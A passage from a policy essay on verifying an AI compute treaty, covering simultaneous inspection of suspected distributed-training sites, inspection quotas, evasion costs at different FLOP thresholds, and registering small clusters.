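A report about one site is useful only if it leads to the others. Inspectors who find a small cluster may not be able to tell whether it belongs to a larger run, and its owner can deny it. The cluster might contain records that point to the other sites. Because modern training can survive the loss of some sites, Rahman advises visiting all the suspected ones at the same time. The treaty's inspection quota would have to allow for this. New START allowed the United States and Russia up to 18 inspections each per year,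 and inspecting one suspected network could use up that many in a day.

### Concentration as a rule instead of a necessity

For most of the past decade, regulators could count on frontier training being concentrated because it worked badly when spread over many sites. Distributed training is becoming more workable, and how much this matters for oversight depends on whether the developer wants to hide it.

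Lawful developers still have good reasons to use large sites. A company that can afford an efficient data center gains nothing from thousands of small ones, so Epoch AI expects frontier companies to avoid training over the internet. Kryś and colleagues add that the biggest companies can adopt any improvement that decentralized projects make. A government that hosts or supervises a dozen linked campuses could therefore see nearly all lawful frontier training, provided the hosts shared their records and could stop a run together.

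The countermeasures work much better against someone trying to evade the rules when the threshold is high. A private group attempting a scattered run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need over a billion dollars, tens of thousands of untracked chips and a large staff, and any of these could expose it. At 10²⁴ FLOP, it would need very little money and very few chips or staff. MIRI's confidence that a secret network would be caught depends mostly on governments finding nearly all the world's chips when the treaty begins. A state would be harder to catch at any threshold, and Rahman doesn't think any single measure would defeat a determined one.

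Strict rules would also restrict decentralized training. Kryś and colleagues see real benefits in it, such as letting hospitals or companies contribute private data without handing it over, and giving people an alternative to a few powerful AI companies. A regime that registered every cluster could still permit such projects if they declared themselves and stayed below the training limit. But participants could no longer join anonymously, and anonymity is the main reason some of them take part.

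This makes the small clusters outside state facilities more important to a hosting policy. A state that hosts the largest runs but never registers those clusters gets almost no protection against training spread over many sites. It could get most of that protection by tracking every chip, even if data centers stayed private.
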